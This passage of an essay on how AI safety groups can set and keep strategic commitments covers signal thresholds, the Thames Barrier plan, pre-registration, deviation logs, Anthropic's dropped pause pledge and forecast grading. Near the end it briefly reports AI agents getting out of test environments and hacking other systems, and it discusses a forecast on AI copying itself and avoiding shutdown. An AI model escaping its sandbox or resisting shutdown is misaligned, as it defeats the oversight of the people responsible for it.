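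Requiring a result to persist works best for measures that arrive often, since waiting for a second monthly figure delays the decision by only a month. It works badly when a single outside event can affect both readings, as a two-year hiring freeze would. The funder could also borrow from O'Brien and Fleming by closing the fellowship after one class with fewer than five placements, but otherwise waiting for two classes with fewer than 15 each. Only the figures on the scheduled dates should count. Staff will still look at the numbers in between, which does no harm as long as they don't close a programme because of them.

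### Combining several signs

A group with more than one sign has to decide whether any of them is enough (OR) or whether it needs them together (AND). Suppose each sign has a 10% chance of appearing if the strategy's main claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, and that the signs are otherwise unrelated:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
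| One sign | 10% | 60% |
| Either of two signs | 19% | 84% |
| Both of two signs | 1% | 36% |
| At least two of three signs | 3% | 65% |

OR suits responses that take little effort, such as a review, and problems that could show up in several ways. McCaslin and colleagues used it for their question about people losing control of their lives, in which any one of the listed events is enough. But each sign added to a list joined by OR raises the chance of a false alarm. A group that watches ten unrelated signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one.

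Requiring every sign (AND) is better for responses that are hard to undo, such as dismissing a team. Requiring two signs out of three often works better than requiring just one or all three, and in the table it beats a single sign on both counts. A group can also use the same signs for two decisions, starting a review after any one of them and closing the programme after two.

All this depends on the signs being fairly independent, and signs about AI often aren't. Three coding benchmark scores from the same model are closer to one sign than to three, because memorizing public code could raise all of them. A coding benchmark, a survey of employers and a count of job advertisements would make a better set.

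### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, has used a plan of this kind for London since 2012. The plan, Thames Estuary 2100, covers the walls and gates that protect the city from high tides, including the Thames Barrier. It must guide decisions worth billions of pounds although nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

*How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, by Reeder and Ranger, explains that the planners started with the defences rather than with climate forecasts. They worked out how far the water would have to rise before the walls reached their limit, before the Barrier no longer gave enough protection, and before modifying the Barrier would no longer be enough. Then they arranged the possible responses into routes that the Agency could switch between. This made the plan less sensitive to errors in the forecasts. When the planners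 cut their worst case for the rise in extreme water levels by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7, their near-term recommendations stayed the same.

The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2014) lists ten indicators, or "triggers for change", including sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the Thames Barrier closes, and public attitudes to flooding. A significant change in any one of them can bring a review forward. Otherwise the Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

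The plan also sets a deadline for deciding on each new defence by counting back from the date when it has to be working, sometimes by 20 years or more. The original plan projected that London would need a new arrangement by 2070, so it set 2050 as the deadline for choosing one.

Several of the problems described above appear in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the plan's first full review. The Agency wants the Thames Barrier to close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but one stormy year did not breach the limit because it is an average, and in most years the Barrier has closed five times or fewer. Over 30 years, 93% of the river flows the Agency analysed had increased, but flows vary so much naturally that the Agency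 couldn't rule out chance and decided to keep collecting data. It also lost a source of data when the pandemic forced it to cancel its survey of public attitudes.

When forecasts change, the Environment Agency changes only the dates for raising the Thames walls, not the heights they must reach. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. It moved the second deadline because it had a better estimate of how long planning and approval take, and it still expected to need the replacement by 2070. An AI safety organization should expect to get its own lead times wrong too.

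Even these dates may be too late. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because the Agency is using the gates more often than it expected (summarized in Greenwich Wire, 2026). The replacement would cost at least £20 billion, according to IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. The 2023 plan allowed 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in operation. On that schedule, the Agency would have to choose by 2030 to have a replacement operating by 2060, and would have needed to choose by 2020 to have one operating by 2050.

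Only five years earlier, the Agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures. That finding was fair, but the data were noisy, so it was weak evidence that nothing was changing. The plan has succeeded in making the Agency move its deadlines when the evidence changed, but nobody knows yet whether it has moved them far enough.

### When the measure moves faster than the reviews

A safety group can copy the rule of fixing the height and moving the date by tying a response to what AI systems can do and leaving the year open. Its staff then don't have to agree about timelines first. The five-year checks, however, would be too far apart for AI. Sea level at the mouth of the Thames rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. SWE-bench Verified went from release to retirement in 18 months, and OpenAI described a rise of six percentage points in its top score over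 half a year as slow.

A short calculation shows how early a trigger has to go off. Suppose a score rises by r points a month, reviews take place every R months, and the response takes L months to carry out. At worst, the score crosses the trigger the day after a review. The group finds out R months later and is ready L months after that. The trigger should therefore be lower than the level at which the group needs to be ready, by

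r × (R + L)

For example, an institute wants a new team in place by the time AI systems can complete half of a private set of research tasks. The score is rising by two points a month, and hiring takes nine months. With yearly reviews, up to 21 months could pass between the score reaching the hiring trigger and the team being in place. The score would rise 42 points in that time, so the trigger has to be 8%. With quarterly reviews, it can be 26%. But if progress then became twice as fast, the quarterly trigger would have to drop to 2%, and in practice the institute would have to start hiring now.

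More frequent reviews bring back false alarms, and waiting for a second reading uses up the time the reviews were meant to save. It is quicker to require two different sources, read on the same date, to agree. The group can also shorten L. If the institute interviewed candidates before it needed them and cut hiring to three months, it could wait until the score reached 38%.

New scores usually arrive with new models, so a group could add a review within thirty days of each flagship release from a few named developers. It should still set a deadline for the next review, in case the developers stop publishing scores or don't release their best models.

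### Deadlines for things that should have happened

Sometimes the evidence against a strategy is that an expected change hasn't happened. Nobody is likely to announce this, so the organization should set a date to check. The Thames plan sets 2040 as the date by which the Environment Agency needs tide forecasts to be accurate to within 20 centimetres for every high tide. If they aren't, the agency will have to keep closing the Barrier as a precaution and may need to raise the walls upstream sooner.

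Suppose the fellowship's staff expect that a real shortage would lead at least one ministry to create a permanent career path for AI specialists. They put the chance at 40% a year if there is a shortage and 10% a year if there isn't. Each year without a career path then multiplies the odds of a shortage by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds:

| Years without a career path | Credence in a shortage |
| --- | --- |
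| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 32% |

Their switching threshold is 40%, so the deadline should be the end of the fourth year. Their credence falls only a little each year, so the deadline is easy to postpone.

This method needs an event that is fairly likely if the premise is true. If the staff expected a career path in only 12% of years with a shortage and 10% of years without a shortage, four years without a career path would lower their credence only from 70% to 68%. A research institute that expects a breakthrough "eventually" has a similar problem. It can't learn much from any deadline until it says what it expects to see sooner.

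A non-event can also have more than one cause. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions is whether 2070 will arrive without any AGI system that meets certain criteria for both ability and alignment. The answer would be yes if the only AGI systems were dangerous, but also if nobody had built one. Somebody worried about AI would draw very different conclusions from the two cases. A group can separate them by counting time from a specified event, for example by asking whether an aligned system exists five years after the first AGI.

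The obvious complication for the fellowship is a general hiring freeze. The staff could agree now that a year with a freeze of six months or more doesn't count, and that they will extend the deadline for this reason only once.

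## Write the commitment down and decide how tightly it binds

The fellowship's funder now has a claim, a measure, a threshold and a date on paper. It still has to decide what happens if the count is 14 and the director has a good explanation. Scientists who register their studies have faced a similar problem, and their experience suggests that writing a plan down helps less than one might hope unless somebody else has a say in changing it.

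### What pre-registration has achieved

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The teams behind all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered them before publishing the results, which meant naming the main outcome in advance.

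Registration may have stopped researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If they had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have looked like successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

But the comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin say. All the trials changed over at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives, such as tougher comparisons for the later treatments, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary care may still have improved, leaving new treatments with less to add.

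Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it approves the plan, promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes, which an editor has to approve, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper held up in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This isn't causal evidence either, because researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Still, it is hard to believe that honest guesses about human behaviour would be right 96% of the time.

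Plain registration, without the review and the promise, has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year. They expected fewer positive results among the registered studies but didn't find them. The registered studies had larger samples, which detect real effects more often, so they could have had fewer false positives without having fewer positive results overall. The two comparisons also counted hypotheses differently. Even so, the most likely explanation for the contrast is that an editor who has promised to publish and who controls changes to the plan makes more difference than registration alone.

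Plain registration also leaves room for quiet changes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at every paper that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The papers had 38 plans between them. Claesen and colleagues set aside four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and seven because basic details were missing. They compared the other 27 with the published studies:

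| What the authors did | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Followed the plan on every point checked | 2 |
| Departed from it and disclosed every change | 1 |
| Left at least one change undisclosed | 24 |

The undisclosed changes mostly concerned the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding participants. They aren't evidence of cheating. Some authors explained that a reviewer had asked for the change, or that they had thought the detail too trivial to mention. The count also understates departures from vague plans, because Claesen and colleagues recorded a departure only where the plan and the paper clearly conflicted. A group can therefore get a perfect record of keeping its commitments by making them all vague.

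### Pre-registration reaches AI research

AI researchers have come late to pre-registration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that the field's conferences and journals did not require it. They recommended it, though they conceded that it can make projects longer and more stressful.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for preregistering experiments that use AI agents as subjects, for example by having them play economic games. A researcher can rerun such an experiment with different wording for pennies. To show how much this freedom can affect results, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

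Some economists have said that it is pointless to register an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, since a researcher can keep trying versions until one works and nobody will see the rest. Publishing the code, which others think is enough, shows only the version the researcher kept. Vaccaro answers the complaint that any single version is arbitrary by saying that researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining them. They can also register estimates and forecasts, not just significance tests, and can still report accidental discoveries if they label them as accidental.

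The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher could explore freely and then register only what worked. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many versions they had tried, which would make lying riskier but not impossible. Strategies have the same loophole, because if the fellowship's staff have already heard from thirty of the fifty fellows, they can choose a threshold they know they will pass. Their plan should list the figures they had seen when they wrote it.

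The choice of measure needs the same care, because the same data can produce one result that sounds like a success and another that doesn't, and researchers could publish either. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100% of the time, because so few posts are. If researchers use the same data to predict how many times people will share each post, they can explain only about 35% of the variation.

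OpenAI has published an unusually complete record of a registered forecast and its amendments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in public use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts without changing the categories, the measurement dates or the tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the real figures until 21 April, but outsiders can't verify this because OpenAI held the data.

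Once they had looked, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts of a rival method, which made the rival look worse than it was. Somebody had also entered 74 incidents per 100,000 replies where the figure should have been 267.7, and this made their own method look better. They corrected both and published the results from all three stages. The p-values in this table show how often a method with no real advantage would do at least this well by chance:

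| Stage | Compared with assuming no change from the last model | Compared with the rival method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

They report that the data did not support their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They also do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, although it is below the usual 0.05, because they had seen the outcomes before making the corrections. Someone who saw only the April forecasts would have overestimated the method.

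### What carries over to a strategy

A safety group can copy most of the paperwork of a registered study, including the single main measure, the dated plan and the record of amendments, but the consequences are harder to copy. If researchers depart from a registered analysis, somebody else can still run the original test on the data. A strategic commitment involves staff, money and reputation, and if the group keeps the fellowship open despite its commitment, nobody can later test what would have happened in 2028 had it closed.

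People at a safety group also have more to lose than psychologists do when the evidence goes against them. A psychologist whose hypothesis fails still has a job and, with a registered report, a publication, while the fellowship's director might end up without either. Psychologists left changes to their plans undisclosed in 24 of 27 studies even with less at stake, so a safety group shouldn't rely on good intentions to hold it to its commitment.

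The registered report suggests promising something in advance to the people a bad result would hurt. The funder could guarantee the director a year's salary whatever the count is, which would give the director one less reason to fight over the parliamentary librarian.

### How strong the response should be

The funder can attach responses of different strengths to the same count:

| Response to fewer than 15 placements | What the funder writes | Where it fits |
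| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic change | There will be no class in autumn 2028. | The count is reliable and the step is easy to reverse. |
| Mandatory review with a stated default | The adjudicator will review the case within 60 days. There will be no class unless they find one of two listed exceptions. | The count is noisy or the step is hard to undo. |
| Promise to reconsider | The staff will think again about the fellowship. | The sign is too weak to justify anything more. |

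A review is worth having only if it is good at telling false alarms from real failures. After a bad count, the staff's credence in a shortage of specialists is 28%. With the payoffs used earlier, closing the fellowship when the shortage is real costs 5.4, because staying would be worth 10 and switching only 6 minus the 1.4 it costs to switch. Keeping it open when there is no shortage costs 3.6. Let r be the chance that a review saves the fellowship when it deserves saving, and w the chance that it saves the fellowship when it doesn't. Compared with automatic closure, the review then gains on average

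0.28 × 5.4 × r − 0.72 × 3.6 × w = 1.51r − 2.59w

This is positive only if w is less than about 0.58r. A careful panel that saves 80% of deserving fellowships and 20% of undeserving ones adds 0.69. A friendly panel that saves 90% and 70% loses 0.45, even before counting the cost of its time. If a promise to reconsider always ends with the staff carrying on, r and w are both 1 and the loss is 1.08, which is everything the staff stood to gain from acting on a bad result.

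The default matters because panels disagree, members resign, and meetings are delayed past the date when applicants need an answer. In most organizations, the unstated default is to continue what they are already doing. By writing "no class unless", the funder requires the people who want an exception to argue for it.

An organization can also bind itself more tightly on some decisions than on others. The funder could stop admissions automatically, since it can reopen them a year later, but hold a review before it dismisses the teachers. The easiest change to carry out is one that requires no action. For example, the board could approve money for the 2028 class only on condition that at least 15 fellows have found jobs. If fewer have, the class goes unfunded without another vote.

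### Who decides

| Adjudicator | Reason to choose them | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | They know the programme best. | Their jobs and friendships may depend on the verdict. |
| Board | It has the authority to act. | It probably approved the strategy and hears about it mostly from the director. |
| Outside funder | It controls the money. | People hide bad news from those who pay them. |
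| Outside panel | Its members have no stake in the result. | It takes time to brief, and is easy to ignore if it can only advise. |
| An opponent, in a joint test | They will look for loopholes before anyone signs. | They may dispute a result they dislike too. |
| The parties to a bet | Both want exact terms. | A bet settles who was right about the count, not what the organization does next. |

Independent judges are of little use if they have no power to change decisions. The Future Fund's jury, for example, could award money but couldn't change a grant. Opponents can also agree on what evidence to watch and still disagree about what it means, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, so while they are still on good terms, they should name a third person to settle disputes.

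A bet is easier to arrange than a panel. Like the staff, the fellowship's director sees a 25% chance of fewer than 15 placements. Suppose a critic puts it at 50%. The two could agree that the director pays $2,000 if the count is below 15 and the critic pays $1,000 otherwise. The director expects to gain $250 on average and the critic $500, so both should be willing to sign. They will also have to decide what counts as a government job, and that decision matters more than the money.

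Most groups would probably do best to divide the work. In the fellowship's case, the survey firm counts the jobs, an outside adjudicator rules on doubtful ones, and the board carries out the response. The adjudicator could borrow a procedure from Claesen and colleagues, who had two people judge each study separately and then agree on an answer. They also sent their assessments to the original authors and changed 14 of 162 judgements as a result, while eight stayed in dispute. The fellowship's director should have the same chance to point out anyone the survey firm has missed, but shouldn't vote on the verdict.

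### The deviation log

A good deviation log lets a reader work out what would have happened under the original plan. Each entry needs the date, the old and new wording, the reason, the name of whoever approved the change, and the figures they had seen by then. The fellowship's log might include these two (with the wording shortened):

| Date | Change and reason | Approved by | Figures already seen | Effect on the count |
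| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September 2027 | A new survey firm takes over because the old one has closed. | Adjudicator | None for this class | None expected |
| 8 July 2028 | Jobs in parliamentary libraries count as government jobs, because librarians brief members on AI. | Adjudicator | A count of 14 | 14 under the old rule, 15 under the new one |

Even if the July change is sensible, it should apply only to later classes, and this year's count should stay at 14, because the staff knew what the change would do to the result. But if the survey firm made an error, such as counting one fellow twice, the funder should correct it at once, whichever side that helps. Williams and colleagues corrected their mistyped figure even though the correction hurt their own case.

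The log should also record proposals that the adjudicator rejected and any decision to override a trigger. After a few years, it can show whether the group tends to make changes that help its current strategy. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt that strategy, at least eight out of ten changes would help it only about one time in eighteen. A board that sees such a pattern should ask who keeps proposing the changes.

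The log won't help if nobody can find the plan it refers to. Claesen and colleagues found several versions of the same plan and files with the wrong study number, so they recommend linking directly to one final version. Few readers will compare the versions themselves, so the group should also ask someone outside the programme to do it once a year.

### Public, private or sealed

A public trigger is the best default because outsiders can ask about it when it comes due. Sometimes a group has good reason to keep one private. Disclosing it might reveal research that the group considers dangerous to publish, which was MIRI's worry in 2018, or tempt someone to manipulate the result. For example, if ministries knew that 15 placements would keep a free supply of trained staff coming, a friendly official might arrange a few short contracts in June to reach that number.

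A sealed deposit is a compromise between publishing a plan and keeping it private. The usual registries time-stamp the plan and let its author decide when to release it, as Hofman and colleagues explain. A group can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. The group should first add a long random string to the file. Otherwise someone who guessed the rest of the wording could try "fewer than 14", "fewer than 15" and so on until the code matched.

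Sealing a plan proves when the group wrote it, but not that it was the only one. A group could deposit one document promising to close the fellowship after a bad count and another promising to expand it, then open whichever suited it. It could also never open an embarrassing one. To prevent this, the group should announce how many plans it has deposited and when it will open them, and give the adjudicator a copy of each to publish on that date. It can often reveal part of the plan, such as the measure and the date, and seal only the threshold.

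### The case for flexibility

Some organizations would prefer not to bind themselves this way. During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its recent outputs and their costs. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI and wrote the account of double crux discussed earlier, replied that MIRI thinks it important to keep its "strategic and tactical flexibility". He said it wants to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one at length, and to avoid favouring work just because its benefits are easy to trace. Sabien added that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI, which doesn't intend to be that "clear and concrete and locked-in".

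The commenter was only partly satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets. The commenter said that other groups change projects just as freely and still have to answer such questions to get grants from funders who care about effectiveness.

Sabien then gave some answers, as an employee's opinion and not MIRI's position. Sabien said the book and the Agent Foundations work had been clear successes, and that a research push, which Sabien dates to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. Sabien also said that when MIRI's staff give a project a percentage chance of success, "we seem to be actually pretty calibrated".

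That last remark is the most useful because it can be checked. MIRI could publish the probabilities and outcomes of its past projects without naming them, which would reveal nothing dangerous. It could also make a commitment about its whole portfolio. Suppose the staff give each of twenty unrelated projects a 10% chance of success. If they are right, there is a 12% chance that all twenty fail. If the true chance of success is 2% per project, the chance that all twenty fail is 67%. Twenty failures are therefore about 5.5 times as likely if the staff are this overconfident. MIRI could promise that after such a run it would review how it chooses projects, and until then it could still start any project it liked.

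Sabien's argument supports the freedom to start projects much more than the freedom to continue them indefinitely. A strange project can have an end date even if nobody has justified the project at length. Donors don't seem to insist on one. MIRI's fundraiser missed its target, but MIRI described the total as the strongest fundraising outcome in its history. So a group can keep its options open and still raise money, at least if it is as well known as MIRI, though it may or may not make better decisions that way.

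A more general argument for flexibility is that the plan may be wrong. Claesen and colleagues point out that following a flawed plan exactly would be bad judgement, and plans about AI can go out of date within months. A group can allow for some of this in advance. Vaccaro would let researchers register rules for later stages of a study, such as switching to harder questions if the models get more than 90% right in the pilot. For events that nobody foresaw, the board needs a way to override the trigger, but using it should be inconvenient. The fellowship's board could require a two-thirds vote, a published reason within thirty days, and a new trigger for the following year. A commitment should also expire after two or three years unless the board renews it, so that people don't feel bound by a plan whose reasons they have forgotten.

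### When a promise becomes expensive

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy and removed its pledge to pause, which shows how a promise can fail when it becomes hard to keep.

The company defended itself by pointing to competition and the ambiguity of its capability levels. If rivals keep going, a pause by one developer would do little to slow AI down and could leave the most capable systems to less careful companies. Stopping is also hard to justify when nobody can tell where a capability level begins. A defender could add that the promise puts pressure on the people who run the tests, since one result could halt the business.

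The case against the revision is that Anthropic should have expected these problems. It already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a pledge to pause matters only if someone else wants to go faster. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to interpret them cautiously, before giving up the commitment to pause. Dropping the pledge also gives other developers less reason to keep theirs, and makes Anthropic's remaining promises look as if they will last only while convenient.

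The critics are right that competition was foreseeable, but that is a better argument for making a narrower pledge at the start than for keeping one that might do no good. The case is limited evidence about safety groups, which face less commercial pressure, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without a policy. But it shows that publishing a commitment and recording every change aren't enough to keep it in place. Outsiders who read the new version couldn't reject it, whereas a journal editor can reject a change to a registered report.

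Before signing, a safety group should therefore ask what would make it break the promise. If the funder's board would keep the fellowship open to avoid losing its largest donor, the board should either write that in as an exception or promise less. Anthropic could have pledged to pause only while no rival had a model of similar ability. That pledge would have sounded less impressive but been easier to keep.

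## Read the result and act on it

Suppose the survey firm reports 14 placements on 30 June 2028. The funder's plan settles what should happen to the fellowship, but the staff still have to accept that the count means what they said it would. Political experts in this position have, on average, changed their minds less than they should have, given their own estimates.

### Experts who had stated their odds

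The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the same title, the basic task was to divide ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election.

To test whether experts follow their own reasoning, Tetlock also asked them before the event how likely an outcome was if their view of the situation was right, how likely it was if the main rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. These answers determine how confident they should be once the outcome is known. Tetlock then asked the experts again how confident they were and compared the actual change with the change their earlier answers implied.

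Tetlock sorted the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and criticize their own views. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, when events went against them, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. When events went their way, foxes shifted by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

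The fellowship's staff have written down the same three numbers: a 10% chance of a bad count if there is a shortage of specialists, a 60% chance if there isn't, and a credence of 70% in the shortage. If they behaved like Tetlock's experts, they would end up here:

| | Credence after a bad count | Credence after a good count | Average, weighted by the chance of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed | 28% | 84% | 70% |
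| Foxes | 45% | 78% | 70% |
| Hedgehogs | 62% | 81% | 76% |

Foxes update too little on evidence both for and against their view, so the confidence they can expect to have after the result equals their confidence before it, as it should. Hedgehogs can expect to become more confident before they know the result, which is incoherent. Neither group's confidence falls below 40%, the threshold for switching, so even a staff of foxes would keep the fellowship open if they decided in July by asking one another how they felt about the shortage.

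The prescribed change depends on the expert's three estimates, and an expert who moves less may have noticed that one of them was careless. That could explain why foxes made about 60% of the prescribed change each time. It is much harder to see how careless estimates would lead hedgehogs to make 80% of it after good news and 19% after bad. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs even moved in the wrong direction.

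Experts also tended to forecast as if the rival view had no chance of being right. The fellowship's director would do the same by putting the chance of a bad count at 10%, which is correct only if the shortage is certain. If the director is 70% confident that the shortage exists, the chance is 25%.

### Seven defences

LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used after a failed forecast. All of them would sound reasonable in a meeting about AI strategy, and they are sometimes justified.

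| Defence | What an AI safety group might say | When it is a fair point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test was flawed | "A coding benchmark can't show whether our control research matters." | Somebody wrote this down before the score came out. |
| An outside shock | "We would have had our testing law if the government hadn't fallen." | The bill was on schedule until then. |
| Almost right | "The treaty resolution lost by only two votes." | The group would have been just as unimpressed by winning by two. |
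| Wrong only on timing | "AGI is still coming, just not by 2030." | The group had named a latest date, and it hasn't passed. |
| Nobody could have known | "Politics is unpredictable, so this tells us nothing." | The group stops relying on its other political forecasts too. |
| The right mistake | "We overrated the danger, but that was the safer way to be wrong." | The group had said it would act on a low probability. |
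| Bad luck | "We said 80%, and one time in five it doesn't happen." | About 80% of its other 80% forecasts came true. |

The timing defence is especially tempting in AI because so many strategies depend on a predicted date. When 80,000 Hours revised its premise, outsiders could suspect it of using this defence, because it had never said after what date it would count the premise as wrong.

Safety groups will also often defend themselves by saying they made "the right mistake", and they will often be correct. Preparing for a danger that had a 10% chance of being real can be a good decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. But this defense covers only the group's decision, not the probability it assigned to the danger. A group that overrated one model's danger should still lower its estimate of the danger from the next.

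The experts Tetlock studied gave themselves credit for near misses but denied it to their rivals. According to LeCompte, Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, and only implausibly large amounts of it raised the hedgehogs' scores to the foxes' level. Tetlock had become interested in the problem after watching advisers explain away their mistakes about the end of the Cold War. According to a summary of the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent, and when both turned out to be wrong, they found reasons why it didn't matter.

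### What became of the AI forecasts

Some of the forecasts that people hoped would settle arguments about AI have come due. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

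The second figure is two and a half times the first, but that ratio does not measure how much more trust the experts, who worry more about AI, have earned. Experts had also expected faster change in climate technology, and there they did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple prediction of no change. The participants' accuracy also had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk. A safety group therefore had little reason to change its estimate of extinction risk because of these scores, but good reason to bring forward any plan that had relied on superforecasters' dates for AI abilities.

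The most promising question in the later study of worried and sceptical forecasters is whether METR or a similar group will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It remains open until 2030. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This brings the world closer to such a finding but falls short of it, because an agent can break into another computer without copying itself, acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. People could also disagree about what counts as copying, since starting a new instance when somebody shuts one down is much easier than breaking into a secured computing cluster and running a large model there.

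A group that had made this question its trigger should therefore record that the trigger hasn't been met, but it should still change its credence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics seem to be people who were rarely moved by theoretical arguments but would be moved by real demonstrations. Their median answers implied that the event would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. If a sceptic now thought the event was as likely as not, the same answers would put the estimate at about 0.55%, more than four times where the group finished in 2023. A worried participant in the same position would go from 20% to only about 22%. These figures are rough, because medians from a group don't describe one person. The Institute looked ahead to 2030 and named no earlier date for asking the 22 participants again, so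 there may be no record of any changes of mind since.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have been quicker to check their own work. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Their method is to write down a detailed path, measure how fast the world is moving along it, and shift the later dates to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if computing power and research staff grow more slowly, as they expect. Their own forecasts had moved later during 2025.

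This is close to a pre-specified update, but it still left a lot to judgement. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical path from their model, but 0.66 times when compared with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. They marked AI's boost to research as behind schedule mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. That arguably made the grade too harsh, according to a comment from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

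The grade also covers only 2025. By July 2026, Wiblin at 80,000 Hours thought the year's evidence had shortened the expected time to AGI again, so a group that had relaxed its plans in February would soon have had to reconsider.

Someone grading another person's forecasts can make commitments too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to drift toward the conclusion they prefer.

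### No Lean Season

Closing a programme is harder than revising a forecast. The charity Evidence Action, which tests and expands programmes against poverty, closed one in Bangladesh called No Lean Season. Farm workers in the north of the country go hungry in the months before the harvest, so the programme lent households about $20 each to let one member travel to find work elsewhere.

In small trials in 2008 and 2014, the loan offer had raised the share of households sending someone away by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%, according to *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023). In November 2017, GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named the programme one of its nine top charities.

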